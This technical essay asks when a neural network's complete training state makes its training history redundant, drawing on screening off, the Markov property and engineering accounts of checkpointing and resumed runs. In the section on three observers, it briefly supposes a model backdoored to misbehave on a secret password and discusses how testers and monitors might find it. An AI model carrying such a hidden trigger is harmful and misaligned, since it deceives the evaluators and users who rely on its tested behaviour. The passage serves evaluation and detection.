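# Neural network weights and training history: when the present state makes the past redundant, in principle and with limited computation

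## The claim that a network's present state makes its past irrelevant

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, over thousands or millions of steps, until the network does its task well. Each step begins where the last one ended, so the complete state of a training run at one moment seems to determine everything that happens afterwards, apart from chance. Someone who knows this state would then seem to have no use for the run's earlier history.

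The claim is correct for an observer with unlimited computing power, and the proof is short. Real observers usually have only a partial description of the network's present state, and they have limited computing power to work out what it implies, so the training history may still be useful to them.

### A training run as a sequence of states

A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. During training, a program feeds the network a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is larger when the outputs are further from the desired ones. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. If the gradient for a weight is 0.1, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0001, so lowering it slightly would reduce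 the loss. A training step consists of computing the loss and gradient for one batch and then changing the weights.

The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight and keeps nothing for later. Adam, a popular optimizer, also keeps two running averages per weight. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) writes out its step; in slightly simplified notation, with g for the gradient of one weight w at step k, it is:

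mₖ = β₁ · mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₖ

vₖ = β₂ · vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₖ²

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η · mₖ / (√vₖ + ε)

Here m is a running average of past gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ are just below one and set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, η sets the size of the step, and ε (10⁻⁸ by default) prevents division by zero. Together, m and v are the optimizer state, which the update rule carries from step to step along with the weights.

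Engineers usually save some information during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, sometimes with the optimizer state and the rest of the training state. A log is a file of measurements that the training program writes as it runs. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, note that practitioners typically rely on loss curves, one for the training data and one for separate validation data. Checkpoints and logs, together with datasets, order files, code and random seeds, form the training record. The record is narrower than the training history, which is what actually happened, including the data, their order, the settings, the interventions and the weights that the run passed through. Deleting the record does not change the history.

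A training run is a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₖ is the complete training state after k steps, meaning everything that the next step depends on. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) writes each step as Wₖ₊₁ = Ψ(Wₖ, Xₖ), where the function Ψ takes the present state Wₖ and a random draw Xₖ, such as the choice of a batch, and returns the next state. W is only the weights for the simplest optimizer, but for Adam the paper enlarges it to include the running averages.

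### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied a name for the relation between such a state and its past. He left *The Direction of Time* unfinished at his death in 1953, his wife Maria edited the manuscript, and the book came out in 1956. In it he coined the term "screening off". A screens off B from C when, once one knows A, learning B does not change the probability of C:

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A)

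The bar reads "given". If A is a yes-or-no matter, Reichenbach required the same equation to hold when A is absent.

Statisticians call this relation conditional independence and usually write it as P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A). This is equivalent to the equation Reichenbach used to define screening off, as Salmon shows in *Probabilistic Causality*. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(B and C | A) always equals P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(B | A) gives Reichenbach's equation, P(C | A and B) = P(C | A).

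*Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2021) gives an example from the British royal family. Haemophilia, an illness in which blood fails to clot properly, comes from a faulty gene on the X chromosome. Women have two copies of the gene, and men have one, which they get from their mothers. Prince Leopold, a son of Queen Victoria, had haemophilia. His daughter Alice carried the faulty gene, and her son Rupert had the illness. If a woman has no faulty copies, her son's risk is 0. If she has one, she is a carrier and his risk is 1/2. If she has two, she is ill herself and his risk is 1.

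Suppose we know that Alice is a carrier of haemophilia, and then learn that her father, Leopold, had the disease. The risk to her son Rupert stays at 1/2, as it would if Leopold had been healthy, because Rupert gets one of his mother's two copies of the gene at random and inherits nothing relevant from anyone else. Alice's genes therefore screen off her father's illness from her son's.

For somebody who knows nothing about Alice, Leopold's illness greatly changes the estimate of Rupert's risk. A man always passes his single X chromosome to his daughters, so a haemophiliac's daughter has at least one faulty copy of the gene. If q is the share of faulty copies in the population, Atkinson and Peijnenburg calculate Rupert's risk, given Leopold's illness, as (1 + q)/2. The same assumptions give q/2 if Leopold was healthy. If q is, for illustration, one in ten thousand, the risks are about 50%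 and 0.005%. Leopold's illness affects Rupert's risk only through Alice's genes, so a person who has read her genes has already taken it into account.

Whether Alice's genes screen off the past depends on how finely one reads them. A crude test might report only "carrier" or "not a carrier", where a carrier has exactly one faulty copy. "Not a carrier" then covers both a woman with no faulty copies and a woman with two. Given that result, if Leopold had haemophilia, Alice must have two faulty copies and Rupert is certain to be ill; if Leopold was healthy, she must have none and Rupert is certain to be well. The two-way result therefore does not screen off the past, although the full three-way reading does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) makes the general point that where the values of a variable screen off two things from each other,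 one should not expect coarser groupings of those values to do so.

### The Markov property

A process has the Markov property, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, when the present state screens off the whole past from the future:

P(Sₖ₊₁ | Sₖ, Sₖ₋₁, …, S₀) = P(Sₖ₊₁ | Sₖ)

Snakes and ladders is a process of this kind. The position of the counters, whose turn it is and the next roll of the die determine the next position, regardless of how each counter reached its square. Blackjack lacks the property if we describe it only by the cards now on the table, because a player who remembers the cards played earlier knows something about the next one. Including the contents of the remaining deck in the description restores the property.

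Whether a process is Markov depends on what counts as its state. A training run usually goes through its data in shuffled order without repeats, so the data it has already used affects what comes next. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) notes that such a run is Markov only when the state includes something like a pointer into the shuffled order.

Any process has the Markov property trivially if its "state" includes its entire past. The complete training state, however, stays roughly the same size throughout training. There are as many weights and running averages after a million steps as after ten, and each step overwrites the old values. It is therefore a substantive fact that this state is enough to make the past irrelevant to the rest of training.

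### What exactly the claim is

Write H for the training history up to step k, and F for anything that happens later, whether an output of the network or a later state of the run. The claim is that

P(F | Sₖ and H) = P(F | Sₖ)

Given the complete training state at step k, the earlier history gives no further information about future outputs or training, as long as any later outside input to the run depends on that history only through the state. If an engineer reads last month's logs and then lowers the step size, for example, the past is redundant only if the state also includes the logs or the engineer's plan.

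Under this claim, the past can still matter as a cause. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, list findings that it does. Networks can lose the ability to fit new targets as training continues, networks that start from an earlier solution can generalise worse than freshly initialised ones, and a disturbance early in training, such as a sensory deficit, can have lasting effects. These effects are compatible with the equation if they work through the state, as Leopold's illness worked through Alice's genes. For Hofmann and Mäder, the open question is whether the path carries information that the state no longer shows.

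How much of the present state is needed to make the past irrelevant depends on whether training is over. A finished model's output depends on its weights, the program that applies them, the input and, if the program picks among several likely words by chance, the random numbers used in sampling. Two copies that agree in all of these give the same output, apart from rounding differences between machines, even if one set of weights came from a year of training and someone typed in the other by hand.

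A network's weights alone do not make its past irrelevant if training continues. Suppose two copies of a network have identical weights and are about to receive the same batch, which gives a particular weight a gradient of 0.1 in both. The running average of that weight's gradients, m, is +0.5 in copy A and −0.5 in copy B, because their recent gradients had opposite signs. The running average of its squared gradients, v, is 0.25 in both. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, Adam's rule lowers the weight by about 0.00092 in copy A and raises it by about 0.00088 in copy B. Nobody could predict this difference from the weights alone. A record of the recent gradients would help, but it would add nothing for someone who also had m and v. Besides its weights, a continuing run needs this optimizer state and several other things, including the random-number state.

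### Three observers

The equation is about probabilities and does not specify who is predicting or with what means. Three imagined observers will help distinguish the cases.

The unlimited observer, who has the complete training state and unlimited computation, can simulate every possible continuation of the run, feed the finished network every possible input, and read off the probabilities. The claim holds for this observer without qualification.

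The bounded observer has the weights but only limited computation. Suppose somebody has trained a network to misbehave whenever the input contains a certain password of twelve lower-case letters. The weights fully determine this behaviour, but an observer who searched for the password by trying inputs would face 26¹² candidates, about 95 quadrillion, which would take some three thousand years at a million tries per second. Anybody who found the right line in the training data would have the password at once. A cleverer way of reading the weights might shorten the search a good deal, though nobody can say in general by how much. Until the bounded observer finds one, the training record contains usable information, meaning information that predictors with limited computation can use to make better predictions, even though it contains nothing new for the unlimited observer.

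The measurement-only observer has only partial measurements of a network, meaning any readings that amount to less than its complete training state, such as test scores, a loss value, or the result of a probe for one particular feature inside the network. Two networks can have the same score but different weights, and the training record may help this observer tell which one it has. More computation doesn't help, because the information that distinguishes the networks is missing from the measurement, but a finer measurement might. The bounded observer, by contrast, has all the weights but too little computation.

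Most people who test models have a limited budget and see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, as when an outside tester sends it questions and reads the answers. For them, it matters in practice whether the model alone is enough or whether they should also ask for data, logs and earlier checkpoints. On the engineering side, Hofmann and Mäder note that a monitor that reads a checkpoint can be applied to any stored model, whereas a monitor that needs the history has to accompany the whole run. If the weights made the training record useless to real testers, a developer could hand over one file and delete everything else without weakening the tests.

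For which observers and which predictions does a network's present state make its training history redundant? Where it does not, what can those observers learn from the training record that they could not have learned from the network itself with the means they have?

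## What the complete state of a training run contains

The past is redundant only for someone who has the complete training state, and a file of weights is only part of that state. *CropCop* (2026) documents a small model for judging plant health, which its developers trained on Kaggle, a website that lends out computing time in limited sessions. So that they could resume if a session ended mid-run, they saved the model, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the loss scaler, an average of the weights, the random-number generators, the epoch (the current pass through the training data), the position within it, the step count and a fingerprint of the settings. Saving all this keeps an interrupted session from silently turning into a different experiment, though it does not by itself raise accuracy.

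### Memory beyond the weights and the batch

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey such components and offer a definition that helps to decide what belongs on the list. They start from what the outer training loop exposes, the current weights θₜ and the current batch bₜ. Training has memory at step t if the history Hₜ still changes the probabilities of the next update Δθₜ:

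P(Δθₜ | θₜ, bₜ, Hₜ) ≠ P(Δθₜ | θₜ, bₜ)

In Reichenbach's terms, the weights and the batch together fail to screen off the past from the next update. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis then enlarge the state:

Sₜ = (θₜ, optimizer buffers, random-number state and order of the data sampler, external queues and banks, …)

If S includes enough, then by construction the probabilities for the next update depend only on S and not on the earlier history, just as the odds of the next card in blackjack depend only on the remaining deck. The formula ends in dots, however, and does not show when the list of components is complete. If two runs agree in every listed component and still have different probabilities for their next update, something is missing from the list.

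The survey sorts the components by source, lifetime and visibility. The sources are the optimizer, the sampler that chooses the data, the path of the weights, external stores such as queues, and what the survey calls meta-state, such as a second network that guides the first. A component can last for a few steps, an epoch, a whole phase of training, or a sequence of tasks. Visibility is whether engineers can reset a component and whether the training program logs it so that outsiders can check what a run carried over.

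Path dependence adds no entry to the state, although it is on this list. Training on batch A and then on B usually gives different weights from training on B and then on A, because the first update changes the gradient for the second batch. This happens even with an optimizer that keeps nothing between steps, but then the whole effect is in the weights, so by the survey's own formula the run has no memory.

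### Weights and the optimizer's averages

The weights hold nearly everything the finished network will use, so a run that loses them has to start again. Later updates may overwrite the effect of an early step at once or leave it in place until training ends.

In a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 32 bits each, the weights take up 280 GB. Adam also keeps two running averages, m and v, for each weight. At the same precision these take up another 560 GB, so optimizer state is two thirds of the 840 GB total. The share is larger when the averages are stored at higher precision than the weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained with 16-bit weights and 32-bit averages, or 350 GB of weights and 1,400 GB of averages. This is a reason to save only the weights when storage is limited.

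How long the averages carry a gradient depends on the constant β. Each step multiplies the old average by β, so after h steps a gradient's contribution has shrunk to βʰ of what it was. Setting βʰ = 1/2 gives the half-life:

h = log(0.5) / log(β)

The half-life is about 7 steps for β = 0.9, 69 for 0.99, and 693 for 0.999. With Adam's common settings, m therefore reflects the last few dozen batches, while v reflects thousands. The OPT team chose 0.95 for v, which cuts its half-life to 14 steps.

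The averages can change the weights even when a batch's gradient is zero. For example, two runs might again differ only in m, which is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. Both have a single weight of 1, β = 0.9 and plain momentum, which subtracts the learning rate (the step size, here 0.1) times m from the weight. After a batch with zero gradient, m is +0.45 in the first run and −0.45 in the second, so the weights move to 0.955 and 1.045. If the gradient stayed at zero, the weights would keep moving toward 0.55 and 1.45, covering about half the distance in seven steps.

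Adam also needs its step count k, which a restart has to keep or reset together with the averages m and v. The averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the usual version divides m by 1 − β₁ᵏ and v by 1 − β₂ᵏ. If a restart resets both averages to zero but keeps a large k, this correction has almost no effect. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a steady gradient g, the first step then uses m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², and the weight moves 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times as far as it should. If the restart instead keeps the averages and sets k back to 1, the first step is about a third of its proper size.

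The developers of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, accordingly warn in its manual that a checkpoint for resuming training must hold more than the model, and they name the optimizer's state first. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, measured the effect of leaving that state out. He fine-tuned a small GPT-2-style language model for 1,500 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and interrupted the runs on schedules modelled on satellites that lose power in the Earth's shadow. He measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

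Runs that restored the full optimizer state ended at 24.86, the same as uninterrupted runs. Runs that dropped both averages at every pause ended at 25.61 when the pauses were short and frequent, and at 25.21 when they were long. The spread over five random seeds was about 0.03 or less, so the difference is real in this setting. Part of it may come from the learning rate, which these runs lowered and raised again after each pause. In an image classifier trained with plain momentum, losing the momentum lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, which is close to the noise. These results come from a one-author company preprint on small models, and I would not assume the effect is the same size in a model with billions of weights.

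*Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* reports experiments that applied one training intervention and then a second, fixed one. The effect of the second depended on the first. Clearing the optimizer's buffers removed this dependence across several image classifiers and two datasets, which is good evidence that the buffers carried the first intervention's influence.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a general procedure for such tests. An experimenter copies the full state into two branches, changes one component in one branch, feeds both the same batches for one or two half-lives, and compares what the two networks do.

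### The learning-rate schedule and the loss scaler

Engineers usually vary the learning rate during training. In the OPT run, it was planned to rise from zero over the first 2,000 steps and then fall slowly to a tenth of its peak. To follow such a schedule, a run must store its position in it, a single number whose effect does not fade as training continues. A run that loses this number restarts the schedule and may take steps ten times too large for a nearly finished model.

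It also matters whether the position in the learning-rate schedule counts pauses in training. Mitra compared a schedule that advanced only during training with one that also advanced during pauses and so lowered the learning rate too early. The image classifier reached 87.34% accuracy with the first and 87.01% with the second, a difference again within the noise. But an earlier draft of his paper had claimed that a special resumption method recovered 60 to 82% of the accuracy lost to interruptions, and he traces that claim to a comparison with the schedule that counted pauses.

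The loss scaler exists because many runs compute in 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. In the float16 format, any value below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero, and gradients can be that small. The scaler multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large factor, which the program divides out before the update. By default, PyTorch starts the factor at 65,536 and doubles it after 2,000 steps without overflow. When a gradient overflows, meaning it becomes too large for the format, PyTorch halves the factor and skips that update. The scaler's state consists of the factor and the count of overflow-free steps.

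If a run has settled at a loss-scaling factor of 1,024 and a restart resets it to 65,536, the factor may need six halvings to return, and the run skips the update for one batch at each halving. *CropCop* reports ten skipped updates and a safeguard that kept the state tied to the optimizer from advancing on them. Runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range than float16, usually need no scaler.

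In the OPT run, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the scaler's factor crashed towards zero around the times when the loss diverged. When they had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, they chose one at which the factor was still at least 1. Resetting the factor fixed some of the failures but not others.

### Averaged weights, teacher copies and BatchNorm

Weights jitter from step to step, so many teams keep a running average of them, which often performs better than the latest weights. Marin, a project that builds language models in public, used a decay constant of 0.995 for its 32-billion-parameter model, a half-life of about 138 steps. If a team loses the average, it can start a new one from the current weights, and the new average will be noisier for a few hundred steps. Training is unaffected, because the next update doesn't use the average.

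Some methods train the network to match the outputs of a second network, the teacher, so the teacher influences the next update. The teacher's weights are often a running average of the network's own. With a decay constant of 0.999, this average reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Replacing the teacher with a copy of the current network immediately changes the learning targets, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis note that resetting or slowing a teacher often changes the stability of training and the final performance.

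BatchNorm is a layer, common in image networks, that rescales each internal signal using its mean and variance. During training it computes these from the current batch, but the finished network uses running averages collected during training. Losing these averages therefore does not affect the next training step, but it can ruin the finished network's outputs. An engineer can rebuild them by passing some data through the network. Libraries usually save them with the weights. LayerNorm, which rescales each example separately, keeps no running averages.

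### Random numbers and the position in the data

Training uses random numbers to shuffle data, to alter images slightly, and for dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at each step (10% in the OPT run). These numbers come from a generator, a procedure that starts from a seed and moves through a fixed sequence. The generator's current state determines all later numbers, however long the run continues. A run often has several generators. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists those of PyTorch, the programming language Python and the numerical library NumPy, and the helper processes that load data need their own seeds.

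If a run loses the state of its random number generator and draws fresh random numbers, it continues differently but equally well on average. Restarting from the original seed is worse, because the run then repeats the random choices of its first steps. The *CropCop* developers avoided the problem for image changes by calculating each one from the seed, the epoch and the image number, so they did not need to save the generator state for this purpose.

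In simple cases, the position in the data is a single number. By default, PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* saves how many batches it has delivered and, after a restart, fast-forwards to the same place. Language-model pipelines are more complicated. According to *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026), such a pipeline holds partly filled bins, into which it packs short texts until they fill a training example; a buffer of examples waiting to be shuffled; and counters that keep the mixture of sources at the right proportions. The next batch therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

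This state can be large. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), which describes a system for saving large models, reports about 1 GB for a data loader with four worker processes. Collecting it held up training for about eight seconds, until the system's developers found a way to prepare it in advance. The state can also be spread over several machines. *Check-N-Run* (2020) deals with recommendation models at a company where one group of computers reads the data and another trains the models. At any moment some records are in transit between the two groups. After a restart, the readers may lack information on which of these records the trainers have used, so the model can train on some of them twice. To prevent this, the readers fetch exactly as many batches as the trainers will use before the next checkpoint, so nothing is in transit when the system saves.

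A few experiments have measured the effect of changing this state. Böther and colleagues resumed training a model with a billion weights on different numbers of GPUs. With a standard data loader, the loss curves varied with the number of GPUs. With their own loader, Zephon, every run received identical batches and the curves overlapped. They compared loss curves, so the test doesn't show whether a finished model would be any worse.

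Mitra's image experiment reshuffled the data after each pause. Uninterrupted runs reached 88.07%, and the run that restored everything except the data position reached 87.34%. Mitra attributes the gap to noise from the order of the data. But all six resumption methods he compared scored below the uninterrupted runs, which looks to me more like a small real loss than noise, although three seeds are too few to settle it.

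Each shuffle of the training data lasts one epoch. Large language models often see most of their data only about once, so their position in the shuffled order matters throughout training. That position and the shuffling rule are also enough to list everything the run has read, so this part of the past can be recovered from the state.

Marin's team wanted a shuffle they could compute without storing a table. They sent item x to position (a · x + b) mod N, where N is the number of items and a and b are fixed numbers. This rule visits every item once, but for some values of a, neighbouring batches contain related texts. Near step 190,000, the training loss jumped and stayed at the new level, while the loss on separate test texts did not change. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a rule that mixed the items better, and the jump disappeared.

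The same stretch of training showed that the state includes the data actually stored on disk. A bundle of mathematics texts contained test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team had changed its code to remove them, but the run read an older copy of the bundle that was still on the cluster. A prediction of what came next based on the current code would have been wrong.

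### Queues, replay buffers and reinforcement learning

Some training methods store past data or network outputs. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal codes to two versions of the same image and different codes to different images. Some contrastive methods keep a queue of codes from earlier batches to compare new codes against. A queue of K codes that receives B new ones per step replaces its contents in K/B steps, so 65,536 codes at 256 per step last for 256 steps. Clearing the queue changes the gradients immediately. A replay buffer holds earlier training examples, which may stay there for the whole run, and the network trains on them again because it otherwise tends to forget earlier tasks.

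In reinforcement learning, the network acts and learns from rewards, so its own behaviour produces its training data. The next update therefore depends on the state of the environment, such as the position in a half-played game or the files a coding agent has changed on a test computer. This state lasts until the episode ends. If a restart loses it, the program can usually abandon the episode and begin a new one, though the training data will differ slightly. Environments that include live websites or human users are harder to handle because nobody can save them and restart them from the same point.

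Many runs take their rewards from a reward model, a second network that scores the main network's outputs. If the reward model's weights stay fixed, they are part of the setup, like the code. If engineers retrain it during the run, the state also includes its weights, optimizer averages and data position. A run that resumes with an older version of the reward model will train the main network toward a somewhat different objective.

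### Arithmetic that differs between runs

Two runs with identical saved states can still drift apart, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee complete reproducibility between versions of the library or between kinds of machine, even with the same seeds. Several of its fast routines for attention, the central operation of most language models, give repeatable outputs but, by default, not repeatable gradients. Many operations have slower, repeatable versions.

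One can treat these differences as chance, which the claim about the present state allows for, but a few of them come from the program's state. When a program first runs a convolution (a common operation in image networks) of a new size, a GPU library may time several algorithms and use the fastest until the program ends. The timing varies, so a restarted run may use a different algorithm and round differently from then on. The choice persists for thousands of steps, and ordinary checkpoints do not record it.

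These differences begin in the last digits of the computed values. Whether they become noticeable depends on the run, and for most purposes engineers accept a statistically equivalent continuation.

### People who read the logs

Engineers monitor large runs and change them along the way. Hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the OPT run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they estimate that it also restarted automatically more than 70 times. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, tried a different optimizer before switching back, and updated their training software mid-run.

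The Marin retrospective describes a run with sudden spikes in the loss. At about step 56,400 the team cut the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, and at step 72,200 it also began limiting the size of the updates, though this limit was accidentally switched off for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 the run no longer recovered from its spikes. The team rebuilt the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps, and then tried another optimizer, which also failed. Finally, it returned to the weights of step 80,000 and added an extra normalisation step inside the attention layers. The loss recovered within about ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the spikes stopped.

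All these decisions depended on earlier measurements, so the past influenced the next step through the engineers. If a program makes the decision by a written rule, the state only has to include the measurements the rule uses. Marin's limit on updates compared each update with the average size of the last 128, so those 128 sizes are part of the state. The team rebuilt the optimizer state partly to supply them. *K2-V2* (2025), on another openly documented language model, describes a program that automatically returned to an earlier checkpoint, but only when a spike in the loss was wide. For such a program, the state must include the recent loss curve.

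Human judgment is harder to record as part of a run's state. The Marin team began without the extra normalisation because an earlier model, with 8 billion parameters, had trained well without it, and the team admits to some hubris on this point in its retrospective. The earlier run therefore influenced the later one through the team's memory of it. The team discarded its failed attempts to rescue the run after step 80,000, so they left no trace in the weights, but they are the reason the team then changed the network's design. Someone who had only the sequence of checkpoints would see that change but not the reason for it.

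*Interactive Training* (2025) presents a tool for changing settings while a model trains, and acknowledges that different experts or AI agents may intervene differently and end up with different models. The tool logs every intervention so that others can replay the run. A replay reproduces past decisions but doesn't help much in predicting the next one. Published accounts usually include less detail than these logs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes research reports for showing what worked and leaving out the late-night debugging and the loss spikes. As long as people may still intervene, the complete state has to include what they know as well as the logs.

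### Which components matter for which purpose

Few people need all of this. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, usually starts with a fresh optimizer and a new schedule. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis ask researchers to report whether they kept the old optimizer state or reset it. The table assumes a fresh optimizer for fine-tuning. For continuation, it assumes the aim is to reproduce what the uninterrupted run would have done.

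| Component | Running the model | Continuing the same run | Fine-tuning with a fresh optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Momentum, Adam averages, step count | No | Yes | No, they start at zero |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | No | Yes | No, a new schedule begins |
| Loss scaler | No | Yes, in float16 | No, a new one starts |
| Running average of the weights | Only if it is the released model | Only for the final average | Only if fine-tuning starts from it |
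| Teacher copy | No | Yes | Only if the new training uses it |
| BatchNorm running averages | Yes | For tests and the final model | Yes, as starting values |
| Random-number state | Only to repeat a sampled output | Yes | No |
| Shuffle order and data position | No | Yes | No, the data are new |
| Queues and replay buffers | No | Yes | Only to rehearse old material |
| Environment and reward model | No | Yes, in reinforcement learning | Only if the new training uses them |
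| Hardware and software versions | For identical digits | For identical digits | For identical digits |
| Logs and operators' plans | No | Yes, if people may intervene | Only if people use them in the new run |

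## What the Markov property proves, and for which questions

For an observer with unlimited computation who knows a network's present state, the Markov property proves that its training history is redundant for predicting what it will output and how it will respond to further training. The property does not prove this for questions about what happened during training or what other models from the same developer are like, and the weights often lack the information needed to answer them.

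### From one step to the whole future

The Markov property concerns a single step: given the state Sₖ, the earlier history H does not change the probabilities for Sₖ₊₁. To extend this, consider two steps. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(Sₖ₊₁ and Sₖ₊₂ | Sₖ, H) = P(Sₖ₊₁ | Sₖ, H) × P(Sₖ₊₂ | Sₖ₊₁, Sₖ, H)

The Markov property allows us to drop H from the first factor, and both H and Sₖ from the second:

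P(Sₖ₊₁ and Sₖ₊₂ | Sₖ, H) = P(Sₖ₊₁ | Sₖ) × P(Sₖ₊₂ | Sₖ₊₁)

The history no longer appears on the right-hand side. Repeating the argument removes it from the probabilities of all later states, so P(F | Sₖ, H) = P(F | Sₖ) for any future event F that depends only on those states and fresh randomness.

Information theory expresses the same result in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty: a fair coin flip has one bit and a certain outcome has none. Its usual symbol is H, which already stands for the history, so Ent will do instead. Ent(F | S) is the uncertainty about F that remains, on average, after one learns S. The conditional mutual information between history and future, given the state, is the further reduction that comes from also learning H:

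I(H; F | S) = Ent(F | S) − Ent(F | S, H)

Since F has the same probabilities with or without H, the two entropies are equal and their difference is zero. Conversely, if the difference is zero, no history that could have occurred changes the probability of F. The equation therefore restates screening off and adds no new information about neural networks. For an incomplete state, such as one without Adam's running averages, the difference is usually positive.

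The result holds regardless of which histories the observer thinks are likely, provided the observer knows the rule for the next step. Someone who had the weights and running averages but not the learning rate could work out the rate from two successive checkpoints. The past would be informative for that person because the learning rate is a part of the state they don't have.

### The data processing inequality

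The information that the state and the history together give about the future can be split in two ways:

I(F; S) + I(F; H | S) = I(F; H) + I(F; S | H)

The second term is zero, as we have just seen, and the last term cannot be negative, so I(H; F) ≤ I(S; F). A similar argument gives I(H; F) ≤ I(H; S). Together these are the data processing inequality, which holds whenever the history affects the future only through the state.

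An observer with unlimited computation can predict a training run's future at least as well from its complete present state as from its complete history. The two are equally good if the history is detailed enough to reconstruct the state. A training record with gaps, such as a dataset without the random seeds, will usually give worse predictions.

The second part limits what anyone can learn about the past from the weights. Achille and Soatto (2017) explain in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that applying a function to data cannot create new information, so no test or probe of the weights can give more information about the training data than the weights contain. This rule, the data processing inequality, does not account for limits on computation. It fails for usable information, because an observer with limited computation may learn more from a processed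 version of the weights than from the weights themselves.

### Future outputs and further training

If any random numbers used in sampling are held fixed, a finished network's output F on an input x is a function of its weights W and x, so Ent(F | W, x) = 0. The training history H has no uncertainty left to reduce, so I(H; F | W, x) = 0.

This applies even to an input that a tester chose after reading the training data. The data may show which inputs are worth trying, as with the password, but they don't change what the network does with a given input. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, point out that standard measures of information can behave oddly for a trained network because it is a deterministic map. An output can have zero conditional entropy and still take an enormous amount of computation to produce.

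How a network responds to further training depends on more than its weights, as the two runs with opposite momentum showed. The past is therefore redundant for this question only if we know the complete state, except in fine-tuning with a fresh optimizer, where the weights and the new set-up are enough.

### Two training bits

A small example shows how a state can determine the future while losing information about the past. A training run starts in state 0 and reads two bits, each set by a fair coin flip. After each bit, the new state is the XOR of the old state and the bit: 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The finished model outputs its state.

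| First bit | Second bit | Final state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the final state is 1. The output is then certain to be 1, and a log of the training bits would not improve this prediction. But the state gives no information about the first bit, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The history contained two bits of information, and the state records only whether the two training bits were different, which is one bit. Someone who also had a log of the first bit could work out the second, although neither the log nor the state alone gives any information about it.

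If the run reads a third random bit, the state alone no longer shows even whether the first two bits were different. The new state is 0 or 1 with equal probability in either case, so without a record of the third bit it gives no information about the first two.

### How a Markov process loses information about its past

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel studied this kind of loss in evolution, where biologists have to infer the past from present organisms. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013), they note that even a deterministic process can lose information about its past, because different earlier states may lead to the same present one, as they do under the XOR rule.

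They also give a probabilistic example, in which a system has two states, 0 and 1. At each step, a system in state 0 stays there with probability 0.96, and a system in state 1 stays there with probability 0.98. After one step, finding the system in state 0 is 0.96/0.02 = 48 times as likely if it started in 0 as if it started in 1, which is strong evidence about where it started. The ratio falls to about 4.5 after ten steps and to about 1.1 after fifty, which is almost no evidence.

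The general result is the Markov chain convergence theorem, which requires the Markov property, transition probabilities that stay the same, a route from every state to every other, and no fixed cycle. Together, these imply that the information the present gives about the past shrinks towards zero exponentially fast. A training run does not meet these conditions, because its step count only goes up and so it can never return to an earlier complete state. The data processing inequality still applies, so information about a past event, such as an early batch, cannot increase as training continues. It does not have to disappear, though, as the position in the shuffled data showed.

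How much information about the past survives also depends on the process. Sober and Steel consider a population of fixed size in which each individual has trait A or trait B. Without mutation, one trait eventually takes over permanently. Suppose everyone now has A, and the two hypotheses are that everyone had A in the distant past or that only 5% did. If neither trait has an advantage, the observation is 20 times as likely under the first hypothesis, however distant that past is. For a population of 100 in which B is 0.9 times as fit as A, their formula gives a ratio of only about 2.4, because A would often have taken over even from 5%. If B is 1.1 times as fit, the ratio is above 20,000.

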